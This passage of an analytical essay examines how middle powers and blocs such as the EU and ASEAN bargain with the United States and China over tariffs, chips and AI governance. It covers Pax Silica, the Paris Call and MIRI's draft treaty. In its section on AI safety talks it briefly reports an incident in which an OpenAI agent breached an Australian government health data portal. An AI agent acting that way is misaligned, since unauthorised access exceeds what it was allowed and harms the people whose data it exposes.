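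The EU's pledge to buy $40 billion of chips is similarly loose. Brookings puts the EU's planned programme of AI "gigafactories" at about €30 billion ($35 billion), including private money, and that has to pay for more than chips. Private buyers could make up the shortfall, but nobody has a clear duty to do so.

Countries that negotiated alone have both the softest and the hardest wording on export controls. The EU's wording falls in between, saying that it "plans" to adopt American-style requirements. In return, the United States promised to try to make chip exports easier once those requirements were in place. Malaysia agreed to align with American controls but received no guarantee of chips in return. Its agreement also required it to adopt measures of equivalent effect when the United States restricted trade with a third country on security grounds. Malaysia's greater dependence could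 explain these terms as easily as the fact that it negotiated alone.

The table also doesn't show how the EU divided the gains and losses among its members. The formula the United States used for its first tariff offers in April 2025 gives a rough idea. It divided the American goods deficit with a partner by American imports from that partner, then halved the result, with a minimum of 10%. The American deficit with the EU was about 39% of imports, so the EU's rate was 20%. If Washington had applied the same formula to each member's 2024 trade figures, Ireland would have faced about 42%, because it sells America a lot of medicine, and the Netherlands only 10%, because it bought more American goods than it sold to America.

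Acting as a bloc therefore probably protected Ireland and left the Netherlands worse off, at least in the opening offer. The calculation leaves out exemptions, which then included medicines, and goods that only pass through Rotterdam, but it shows why the same 15% tariff could be a success for one member and a poor result for another.

The Greenland dispute is a better test of what a bloc adds. Six of the eight countries that President Trump threatened in January 2026 were EU members. The EU discussed tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, and the European Parliament stopped work on the 2025 deal. Trump dropped the threat four days after making it. Financial markets had also fallen and NATO had opened talks on Greenland, so retaliation may not have been decisive, but Denmark alone could not have threatened it on that scale.

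### Ten countries in ASEAN, ten sets of tariffs

In April 2025 the United States announced tariffs on all ten countries that then belonged to ASEAN. The bloc's economic ministers agreed not to retaliate, and Anwar Ibrahim, prime minister of Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, asked for a meeting between President Trump and ASEAN's leaders. Anwar said in May that the members had agreed that no member's deal with the United States should harm the others, and the governments then negotiated separately.

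| Country | Rate announced in April 2025 | Rate set by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | 24% | 25% |
| Cambodia | 49% | 19% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 19% |
| Laos | 48% | 40% |
| Malaysia | 24% | 19% |
| Myanmar | 44% | 40% |
| Philippines | 17% | 19% |
| Singapore | 10% | 10% |
| Thailand | 36% | 19% |
| Vietnam | 46% | 20% |

ASEAN had few of the tools needed for a common position. It is a free-trade area without a common external tariff, so its secretariat could not offer Washington access to a single market. Its decisions require consensus, and its members wanted different things. Singapore had little reason to join a dispute over its 10% tariff, while exports to the United States were worth roughly 30% of Vietnam's economic output. ASEAN has negotiated trade agreements as a group before, but over years and without a tariff deadline.

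The members were also competing for the same factories. A clothing or electronics company that faced a 46% tariff in Vietnam could consider Indonesia, so each government wanted a lower rate than its neighbours. As with the investment treaties, this competition gave each one a reason to settle even if no dominant partner was trying to divide them. Vietnam announced its deal first, in early July, but gained no visible advantage from doing so and ended with a slightly higher rate than five members that settled later.

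Six of the ten still ended with tariff rates within one percentage point of each other, and negotiating as a bloc might not have obtained a lower common rate. Their obligations differed more, because the long, detailed texts of October 2025 bound only Malaysia and Cambodia. A joint position could have been more useful on the clauses about export controls and dealings with China, where one member's concession affects the others' supply chains.

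On 28 October 2025, two days after accepting the "poison pill" clause in its agreement with Washington, Malaysia joined the other ASEAN members in signing an upgraded trade agreement with China. Washington did not invoke the clause. It may never have intended to, or it may have been unwilling to punish one country for an agreement that ten had signed. If the second explanation is right, even a loose bloc can give its members some protection.

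### Pax Silica

The United States has since gathered many of these partners in a single group, Pax Silica, though it still admits them one by one. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration in December 2025, according to VOA. KBS World also lists Britain among the first signatories. The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits them in general terms to reliable supply chains and trustworthy AI systems.

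In January 2026 the EU and the Netherlands were still outside Pax Silica, which Science|Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* took as a further sign of the rift between Europe and the United States. Qatar and the UAE had already joined by then. Finland and Sweden joined before the EU, which joined in June. Brookings counts 24 signatories, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

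France initially opposed the EU's entry. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, repeats a Euronews account that France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". France is not among the individual members listed in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), so it takes part only through the EU. The earlier national signatures probably weakened its case, because European countries would have been involved even if the EU had stayed out.

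The United States and the EU want different things from the group. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". This conflicts with the EU's aim of building alternatives. In July 2026 an EU delegation was in the United States to arrange a separate technology dialogue, expected to cover frontier models and chip supplies. An EU official told Axios that the bloc's legislation was "not up for negotiation".

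#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States signed a second, more specific text with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. They agreed that protecting two broad categories is a "shared endeavor". The wording, which Tulsa Today reprints, defines them as follows:

- *Sensitive technologies* are goods, software, materials, knowledge and means of production essential to AI supply chains, if theft or transfer could give hostile actors a military advantage or "undue economic leverage", or otherwise put security at serious risk.

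- *Critical infrastructure* includes ports, transport, communications and energy networks, along with the digital platforms that manage them, if disruption, hostile control or leaked data would cause significant harm.

The signatories did not define a hostile actor or name a body to decide who is one. Readers could disagree about whether a Chinese-owned port terminal in Greece falls under the second category. The signatories also refer to enforcing their "respective policies", so each government can argue that its own law still governs. iFeng's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) notes that the signatories have not agreed on a common list of controlled technologies or on binding limits on exports to China.

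The benefits are equally vague. The text recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" but contains no commitment to supply chips or models. Key4biz warns that European governments may end up coordinating restrictions without receiving equivalent guarantees on technology, investment or industrial development.

Smaller states' influence will depend on the five proposed working groups, which would cover supply chains, security, innovation policy, AI adoption and secure hubs. The declaration gives no voting rule, and the United States convenes the meetings. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could deliver within six months. That period would be a fair test of smaller states' influence. If the groups begin to write common control lists, it will matter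 whether a smaller state can block an entry or only comment on it.

The text contains one small concession, a footnote that allows other participants to read "super intelligence" as "artificial intelligence". The US government now uses the new term by executive order, as The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to the term, to vague definitions and to risks for their freedom to regulate. The footnote meets the first objection, but the definitions remain broad.

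No EU member was among the first ten signatories. Ten days after the signing, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to nine partners of the United States, although it may have been describing the original ceremony. If Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands sign alongside the Commission, as expected, the United States will again deal with the EU as a bloc and with some of its members separately. Those members may gain their own seats in the working groups. A member without its own membership, such as Portugal, would have to rely on the Commission to represent it.

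#### China's objection

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed ideological divisions and closed groups in the field, VOA reports. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" that was politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. American officials had said at the launch of Pax Silica that it was not meant to isolate any one country.

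China's complaint is more convincing about the draft State Department letter, which would have made members choose between groups, than about the declaration, which leaves them free to trade with China. China also has its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 founding members and gives some smaller states an alternative they can cite in talks with Washington. The two home states were also preparing to discuss AI safety directly at Shenzhen, four days after the nine partners signed.

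## How negotiators argue about bargaining power and representation

Governments disagree openly about whether smaller states should bargain together, but the officials who make these arguments are often in the middle of a negotiation. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, Carney told Politico at the end of October 2026 that he would wait for the next American president if Donald Trump did not offer Canada an acceptable trade deal. He may have meant it, but a prime minister who badly needed a deal would also have good reason to say this, because the other side might offer more if it believed him.

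American officials have similar incentives. Pete Hoekstra, the US ambassador to Canada, said in October that Carney had twice walked away from "the best trade agreement" Canada could expect, as Krayden (2026) reports in *Is Mark Carney choosing China over a trade deal with Trump?*. If Carney had believed that, he would have been more likely to accept the agreement.

Statements like these are weak evidence of motive. Admissions against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight, such as the Malaysian minister's concession that his country's deal was lopsided. Private records are also more useful. In one from 1967, a German official contradicted his own ambassador on industrial espionage. Speeches are better evidence of which objections a government expects to face. Carney said at Davos that his plan was not "naive multilateralism", presumably because he expected critics to call it that.

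### Carney's case for combining

In *Davos 2026*, his speech of 20 January, Carney (2026) argued that great powers can act alone because they have the markets, armies and leverage to dictate terms. He said that middle powers that negotiate only bilaterally with such a power accept what it offers and "compete with each other to be the most accommodating", which he called the "performance of sovereignty while accepting subordination". The same could be true of a bloc. The Irish Times' *Mark Carney says rules-based global order is over* (2026) applied his argument to the EU, whose members had just faced American threats over Greenland.

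There is good evidence for the competition Carney described. Developing countries competed for investment treaties after rejecting similar terms as a group, and ASEAN members settled their tariffs with Washington one by one. Sellers in the Copenhagen experiment also succeeded more often when they approached buyers one at a time.

Carney's own government has shown signs of it too. When the United States announced tariffs on 14 major trading partners in late November but left Canada off the list, trade minister Dominic LeBlanc took this as good news for the talks. *Trade talks expected to continue* (Buffalo Toronto Public Media, 2026) reports that Diamond Isinger, a former adviser on relations with the United States, was more cautious about welcoming tariffs on Canada's partners. Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, also said she wanted the "most preferential access" for Canadian businesses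 (CityNews, *Trade negotiator says interim deal possible after U.S. midterms sent clear message*, 2026), and such access is worth most when competitors do not have it.

But a state that negotiates alone sometimes refuses what it is offered. Canada suspended its talks in August over last-minute demands it considered unacceptable. The United States responded with 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada imposed its own tariffs in September. According to LB.ua, Carney later said that Washington had dropped demands affecting Canadian culture, the protection of French and Canada's right to make other trade agreements. If he is right, Canada avoided something like Malaysia's "poison pill" without negotiating through a bloc.

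By early December, Canada had suffered heavily for its refusal and still had no deal. Trump had also threatened to double tariffs on Canadian cars and parts to 50% on 1 January 2027. A state can refuse alone if it can bear the penalty, but many smaller states could not bear it for long.

Carney also argued that countries can build resilience more cheaply together than separately. This could be true even if joint bargaining gained them nothing, because the savings come from sharing costs. On AI, he said Canada was working with other democracies so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and "hyper-scalers", the largest cloud companies. A shared model or data centre would also improve its members' outside options, as long as they stayed in the project.

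### Do middle powers share enough?

Most of Carney's critics doubt that middle powers have enough in common. The Lowy Institute points out that they disagree about what the problem is. Some rely on alliances, while India avoids close ties to any bloc. IP Quarterly compares middle powers with the Non-Aligned Movement of the Cold War and concludes that they lack the "ideological glue" for a deeper movement. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) observes that countries in similar conditions do not automatically have the same interests.

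A bargaining group does not seem to need a shared ideology. EU governments negotiated a common text on border data while they disagreed about migration and much else. The bargaining models suggest that a group needs members who offer much the same thing, or who can build something together. Two countries with suitable sites for the same data centre could gain from a joint position even if they voted differently at the United Nations.

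Differences in dependence are a more serious problem. Japan relies on American forces for protection against China, so it cannot hedge by making deals in Beijing as Canada has done, according to *As Trump courts Xi and Putin, middle powers make their own moves*, a Reuters analysis in Prothom Alo. The same American threat would therefore put very different pressure on two members of one coalition. In *Carney's Remarkable Message to Middle Powers* (Besch, Feldstein and colleagues, 2026), Feldstein thinks Canada's best option is to increase its bargaining power by working with other middle powers. His colleague Stewart Patrick expects that building solidarity among them will take years, partly because most Western middle powers still depend on the United States for security.

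Atlantic Council's *Don't fall for the middle-power mirage* argues that the United States used to bring middle powers together and that nobody has replaced it. Carney first supported the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, then said days later that his support came with "some regret". This shows how hard it is to break with Washington on security, but it is weaker evidence about chips or AI models, where a government can disagree with the United States without leaving an alliance.

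A coalition may also provoke the pressure it is meant to resist. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *A middle powers club would make the world more dangerous*, calls Carney's proposal a "risky new way of doing business". The United States has already threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went ahead with a trade deal with China. Feldstein notes that economic threats work better on allies than on rivals, because allies have more to lose from a break in relations.

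Members could deter such threats by agreeing to respond together. Thorsten Benner argues in *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (Internationale Politik, 2026) that Carney's appeal logically leads to such a mechanism. It would have required Europeans and Canadians to support Japan when China punished it over its prime minister's remarks on Taiwan. Benner thinks the mechanism is a long way off. The EU's record supports him, since its members never required visas from Americans to help the members whose citizens still needed visas for the United States.

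#### Canada's separate deals

Benner also accuses Carney of doing what he warned others against. Days before the Davos speech, Carney was in Beijing to agree a "strategic partnership" with Xi Jinping. In November he and Xi extended a tariff deal through 2028. China gave relief to a further C$400 million of Canadian goods, and Canada lowered barriers to some Chinese steel and aluminium.

In the speech, Carney openly listed the partnership with China along with 12 other trade and security agreements signed in six months. He warned about countries that negotiate *only* bilaterally with a dominant power, a narrower claim than some critics suggest. Canada's free-trade agreement with the Philippines and its nearly finished one with ASEAN do not fit that description. They improve Canada's outside option in talks with Washington, but only a little so far. The government estimates that the ASEAN agreement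 could add almost C$2 billion to the economy, which is small compared with Canada's trade with the United States.

Canada's deal with China is harder to defend. It may help Canada bargain with Washington, but Canada negotiated alone with another dominant partner while China was pressuring Japan. If Canada and Japan had a common position on China, the agreement would look much like a side deal.

#### Different coalitions for different issues

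Carney proposes to handle the problem of diversity through "variable geometry", in which a country joins different coalitions on different issues. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* defends this as a pragmatic way to constrain the United States and China without confronting them. It would let Japan cooperate with Canada on critical minerals without the two needing a common policy towards Beijing.

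Forming a coalition on a single issue is a good answer to the complaint that middle powers do not agree on everything. It also fits the bargaining models, because such a coalition can consist of states that offer similar things. But its members cannot easily trade support on one issue for help on another, a weakness that Benvenisti and Downs found in narrow agreements.

A permanent core could help a middle-power coalition. Emerson (2026), in *A 'middle power coalition' and why this has become a global necessity*, argues that the EU and its members must play a major part in such a coalition. At a summit in Montreal in October 2026, Canada and the EU announced an alliance to protect like-minded countries from pressure by large powers, and agreed to coordinate their economic security policies. The EU would bring a large market and experience of negotiating as one party, but the other members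 would have to worry about how much of the coalition's position the EU decided.

### The case for dealing alone

Singapore has argued for negotiating separately from ASEAN since well before the current tariff disputes. In November 2000 it signed a trade agreement with New Zealand and agreed to open talks with the United States, while other ASEAN members moved more cautiously. Malaysian officials worried that Singapore would become a back door into the region's markets. Singapore's prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, argued that countries able to run faster should not have to wait for those that did not want to run at all.

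Goh argues that bilateral deals are faster and that neighbours cannot veto them, and the European cases support both points. Britain got access to American-held electronic evidence while the EU was still negotiating, and the six countries that signed visa memoranda in 2008 gained visa-free travel in less than a year. But Malaysia's response to Singapore also supports Carney, because a quick deal that benefits the country signing it can still start a competition that harms the group. By 2006 Malaysia had signed an agreement with Japan and opened its own talks with Washington.

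A government can also give more attention to its own needs when it negotiates alone. Britain's 2025 trade deal with the United States, which Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced at a Jaguar Land Rover plant, let Britain export 100,000 cars a year at a 10% tariff, roughly as many as it had been selling there. An EU negotiator would have had to weigh British cars against German ones, Irish medicines and French wine. In 2026 Starmer called his approach to Washington, Beijing and Brussels "common sense", according to the Atlantic Council.

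Some leaders inside a bloc complain that its negotiator is weak. In July 2025 Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, said that Trump had eaten Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, "for breakfast", and that Britain had obtained a better deal. Whether Britain got the lower US tariff depended on the product, because its 10% was added to existing duties while the EU's 15% included them. On a product with an ordinary duty of 2%, a British exporter would have paid 12% and a Hungarian one 15%. With an ordinary duty of 8%, the British exporter would have paid 18% and the Hungarian one still 15%. Orbán was a frequent critic of the Commission and an ally of Trump, so he had reasons to blame Brussels whatever the terms.

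Nor does Britain's result show what Hungary would have received, because Britain had faced the lowest American rate from the start.

### Consensus in world trade talks

A state that fears being outvoted may prefer a forum where every member must agree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) works by consensus, as did its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), so in principle the smallest member can block a decision. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) examines how the most powerful members still got what they wanted.

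Steinberg distinguishes two kinds of bargaining. In *law-based* bargaining, states rely on their procedural rights. A state that would lose from a proposal can block it, so the result should leave everyone better off and divide the gains roughly evenly. In *power-based* bargaining, states also use pressure from outside the rules, such as threats to close their markets. Consensus then produces lopsided results and may leave some states worse off. He found that governments opened trade rounds with law-based bargaining but used power-based bargaining to close them, when they settled the binding commitments.

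The end of the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO in 1995, shows how this worked:

1. The United States and the European Community put nearly all the new agreements into one package. It included rules on patents and services that many developing countries had resisted.

2. The package contained a new legal version of the GATT. Only countries that accepted the whole package would enjoy its benefits.

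3. The Americans and Europeans then left the old GATT. A country that stayed behind would have lost its guaranteed access to the two largest markets.

Every developing country could still refuse to join, but refusing would now do it much more harm. Suppose the old arrangement was worth 6 to a country and the new package only 5. The country would block the package if doing so kept the old arrangement in place. Once the countries with the largest markets leave that arrangement, staying out is worth perhaps 2, so the country signs and ends up 1 worse off than it was originally. This is also why a European veto did little to protect members in the talks on passenger data.

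Steinberg thinks powerful states kept the consensus rule because they learned from the discussions what others would accept, and because agreements among formally equal states looked more legitimate. He calls the result "organized hypocrisy". Negotiators from developing countries describe the process in Kwa (2003), *Power Politics in the WTO*, which includes a chapter on "manufacturing consensus". Its publisher, Focus on the Global South, campaigns against the WTO's approach to trade, so the accounts may not be typical. But they show that some delegates did not consider their formal veto enough.

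The veto has sometimes worked. At the WTO meeting in Cancún in September 2003, African and other developing countries refused to open talks on new subjects such as investment, and the meeting collapsed. Robert Zoellick, the US trade representative, responded in the *Financial Times* that America would pursue free trade with "can-do" countries instead of waiting for the rest. The developing countries could not stop the United States from raising the new subjects in those separate talks.

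### Why American officials prefer separate talks

Zoellick had been open about this strategy before Cancún. He wanted to use bilateral and regional agreements to make countries compete to open their markets, which would give the United States more leverage everywhere. His aim was freer trade, and he thought his partners would gain too. Still, the dominant partner was stating as its policy something close to Carney's account of how smaller states lose bargaining power.

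Robert Lighthizer, trade representative in Trump's first term, said more bluntly in September 2017 that a country with an $18 trillion economy could do better by negotiating individually, and that bilateral agreements were easier to enforce. His point about enforcement fits Maggi's model, in which a strong state can punish a weak one, but a weak state cannot punish a strong one on its own.

Wilbur Ross, who became commerce secretary in 2017, argued that the United States was the one at a disadvantage in regional talks, because each partner would win another concession from it. The text of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which he was criticising, gives this argument little support, since it kept more wording from earlier American agreements than from those of any other member. The United States could still have made concessions elsewhere to secure that wording, but the smaller members had clearly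 not taken over the drafting.

American officials do not always prefer separate talks, as they showed when they later accepted a common framework on border data. Even if a bloc cannot force Washington to negotiate with it, it might persuade American officials to do so by offering to move quickly.

### Who may speak for whom

A bloc with strong bargaining power can still represent some of its members badly. To judge how well it represents them, it helps to ask who authorised its speaker, who can correct the speaker, and who bears the result.

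On 30 December 2020 the EU and China announced an investment agreement in principle. The Commission had a mandate from all the member states, but the German chancellor and the French president also joined the final call with Xi Jinping. Germany held the Council's rotating presidency at the time; France did not. Ivan Scalfarotto, a junior minister in the Italian foreign ministry, objected to the French president's presence. Poland's foreign minister, Zbigniew Rau, had already asked for more consultation. Both ministers feared that the largest member states were using the bloc to pursue their own trade with China. The European Parliament was able to check the negotiators and later froze the agreement, but it did so in response to Chinese sanctions on some of its members rather than to this concern.

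| Speaker | Who authorised the speaker | Who could correct the speaker | Who bears most of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission in the border-data talks | The member governments | The Council and the European Parliament | Travellers and national authorities |
| United States in the 1980s missile talks | Its own government, after a joint NATO decision | Allies, mainly by objecting or refusing missiles | The countries hosting the missiles, among others |
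| Carney at Davos | The Canadian government | Canadian voters; other states could only disagree | Canada, if the United States retaliated |

Nobody had authorised Carney to speak for middle powers in general. Other governments could ignore his speech, but the lack of authorisation would matter if Canada negotiated on their behalf over access to AI models, because a deal that suited Canada could leave them with obligations they had not accepted.

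### France, Mistral and the EU AI Act

A home state can also influence a common position from inside a bloc, as critics accused France of doing in 2023. The EU was then finishing its AI Act, which the Commission had first designed mainly to regulate uses of AI, such as hiring software. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added duties for developers of *foundation models*, general systems that others use to build applications. By the autumn, negotiators were discussing stricter rules for the most capable models.

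France, Germany and Italy objected in November. In a joint paper, they proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct and publish technical descriptions of their models, with no penalties at first. France had a promising developer, Mistral, which was only a few months old. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. Germany had a smaller developer, Aleph Alpha. Thierry Breton, the French member of the Commission responsible for the Act, said that Mistral was defending its business rather than the general interest.

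The French government gave other reasons, arguing in the joint paper that the risks came from how people used AI, not from the technology itself. President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating technologies it no longer produced, while its competitors moved ahead under lighter rules. French officials also wanted to protect *open models*, which developers release for others to run and modify.

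These reasons are compatible with the accusation. A successful Mistral would have helped France most, but it would also have given Portugal or Estonia an alternative to American suppliers, and the suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026 made that alternative look more valuable. But the smaller members would have shared the risks of weaker rules without getting the jobs or the tax revenue. The argument that Mistral offered an alternative to American suppliers also became somewhat weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment.

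France, Germany and Italy could not block the law on their own. A law of this kind normally needs the support of at least 55% of EU member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking it takes at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population. The three countries had about 47% of the population, so they needed only one more government, and even a small member state would have been enough.

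The compromise of December 2023 kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones for those that posed "systemic" risks. A model was presumed to pose such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level Mistral's models had not reached at the time. Most open models below that threshold received lighter duties, and developers could use a code of practice to show compliance. The three governments won some of what they wanted but not self-regulation, and all 27 governments approved the text in February 2024.

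The outcome shows that smaller states need protection from a developer's home state inside their bloc as well as from the dominant partner outside it, though it does not prove that France acted for Mistral or that the exemptions were bad for other members. In talks with the United States on frontier models, the Commission might have to represent both France, which wants room for its own developer, and members that only want reliable access and strict safety rules. If the agreement required unanimity, France or any other member could block it alone.

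## AI safety talks and draft treaties led by the developers' home states

A small EU member such as Portugal can vote on what the Commission may seek in talks about AI models, but it has no vote in the AI safety talks that the United States and China agreed to hold in September 2026. An accident with a frontier model could still easily affect Portugal. According to VOA, Australia's government has already reported such an incident, saying that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that takes actions on its own, had breached a government health data portal.

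In the autumn of 2026, governments tried to address such risks in three ways. The two home states held talks with each other, a larger group of states published joint demands, and a few governments signed a declaration with the developers.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in late September. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, as well as a communication channel between the two governments for incidents, in a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

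Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would first need domestic rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Australian breach would not meet that threshold, and even if it did, Washington would have to notify Beijing, not Canberra.

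The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He once said the agreement covered "any military decisions" and once said it covered major operations, a much weaker promise. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

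On the same day, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, as News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports. He seemed to threaten both to stay out of a global agreement and to stop other governments from making one. He had also said in September that America would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The dialogue is therefore unlikely to produce a treaty soon that slows AI development.

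Even modest talks could produce definitions that other states later have to accept. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, urges India to influence the meaning of "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle them. It also argues that rivalry for markets will make it hard for Washington and Beijing to collude, which gives countries like India some leverage.

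That rivalry can also hurt third countries. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. A country that hosts such a data centre could lose business over a dispute it has no part in. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two governments left their disagreements over chips and export controls unresolved.

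### Two calls that other states can sign

On 21 September, shortly before the Washington summit, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Their countries included Germany, Canada, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Neither home state signed, and France, Britain, India, Japan and South Korea were also missing from the September list.

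The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, with enough access for independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They said UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. They also wanted countries in every region to have access to trusted evaluation, which would help states with few specialists of their own. But the signatories mostly described what others should do and set no deadlines for themselves.

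The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after a meeting that President Macron hosted. Published lists of its signatories differ. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which relies on the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one company, Sakana AI. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that the leaders of those three countries took part in the meeting but does not list them as signatories. The list of six countries is more likely to be right, because the Dutch government may have counted leaders who attended but did not sign.

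OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to keep the ability to shut down the models they control, even during training. They also agreed to support outside evaluation, but only where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could claim it already does enough. Governments and developers jointly promised to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help countries that had not signed.

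*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, and Google and Meta did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has explained how the signatories would enforce the declaration.

| Format | Who agreed to it | What they promised | What an outside state can demand |
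|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue and channel | The two home states | To exchange views and set up a channel for incidents | Nothing |
| Call for Control | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, as of 21 September | Little of their own; they call for testing, shared reporting and a possible UN institution | Nothing, though it can join |
| Paris Call | Probably six governments, with ten companies and four civil-society groups, as of 10 November | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, common evaluation and early warnings | Nothing enforceable; it can join and use published results |

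Unlike the other two formats, the Paris Call gives smaller states a promise from American developers, even though the American government did not sign. If OpenAI failed to warn Canada about a serious incident, the Canadian government could point to a text the company had accepted. But a developer can keep such a promise only while its home state allows it. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models would have overridden any assurance of access Anthropic had given Canada.

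The most useful passage for a state in Australia's position may be one in which governments recognise that their laws should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including harm across borders. If they act on it, victims abroad could have a claim in court without waiting for their own government to negotiate one. Three EU members signed the Paris Call individually, but Al Bayan notes that the list of participants included no official EU representative. The EU's AI Act already regulates the same companies, so the three governments added a voluntary arrangement to a binding one they share with the other 24 members.

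### A draft treaty with a council of two

None of these texts would stop a developer from training a more powerful model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, has drafted a treaty that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, but their draft is detailed enough to show how a treaty led by two home states could affect all other countries.

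The draft limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones are allowed without it. To enforce these limits, governments would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared facilities that inspectors can monitor, within 120 days. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one.

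An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its initial members. It would act by consensus and appoint the head of a technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. The council's members would fund the regular budget. They could invite other governments to a debate and share sensitive information with them, but those governments would have no right to attend.

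Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for having so few decision-makers. The council should reflect the fact that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers. The parties must be able to change the rules quickly as the technology develops, which gets harder with every government that has to agree. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI may join the council later, and leave those states to negotiate their own entry.

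The need for both powers justifies giving each a veto, but not excluding other states. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two powers would therefore need help from other governments almost from the start. The argument about speed is stronger, because AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

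The IAEA's board of governors, which oversees nuclear inspections, is a weaker precedent for Scher and colleagues' council than they suggest. Most of the board's 35 members have no nuclear weapons.

#### The draft and the six tests

The draft's *terms* let other parties keep using today's AI models and buy chips under supervision. In return, they give up larger training runs and some research on algorithms and chip design. Whether this is a good bargain depends mostly on how dangerous a government thinks superintelligence is. Without an agreement, the home states would continue a race that smaller states cannot control. A government that considers the risk remote would give up a lot and gain very little, but one that believes the race has a 10% chance of killing everyone should probably sign, even if the treaty fails every other test.

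The draft does worse on *equal treatment*, although its training limits apply to everyone. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve each medium-sized run in writing. The two powers could therefore check each other's laboratories. A Dutch university would need approval from both, while the Netherlands could not approve or block anyone's research. The Dutch government would also need the council's consent before ASML could sell a lithography machine to Japan, even if Japan had joined the treaty. It would thus lose the power to issue its own export licences, which it had worked to keep in 2023.

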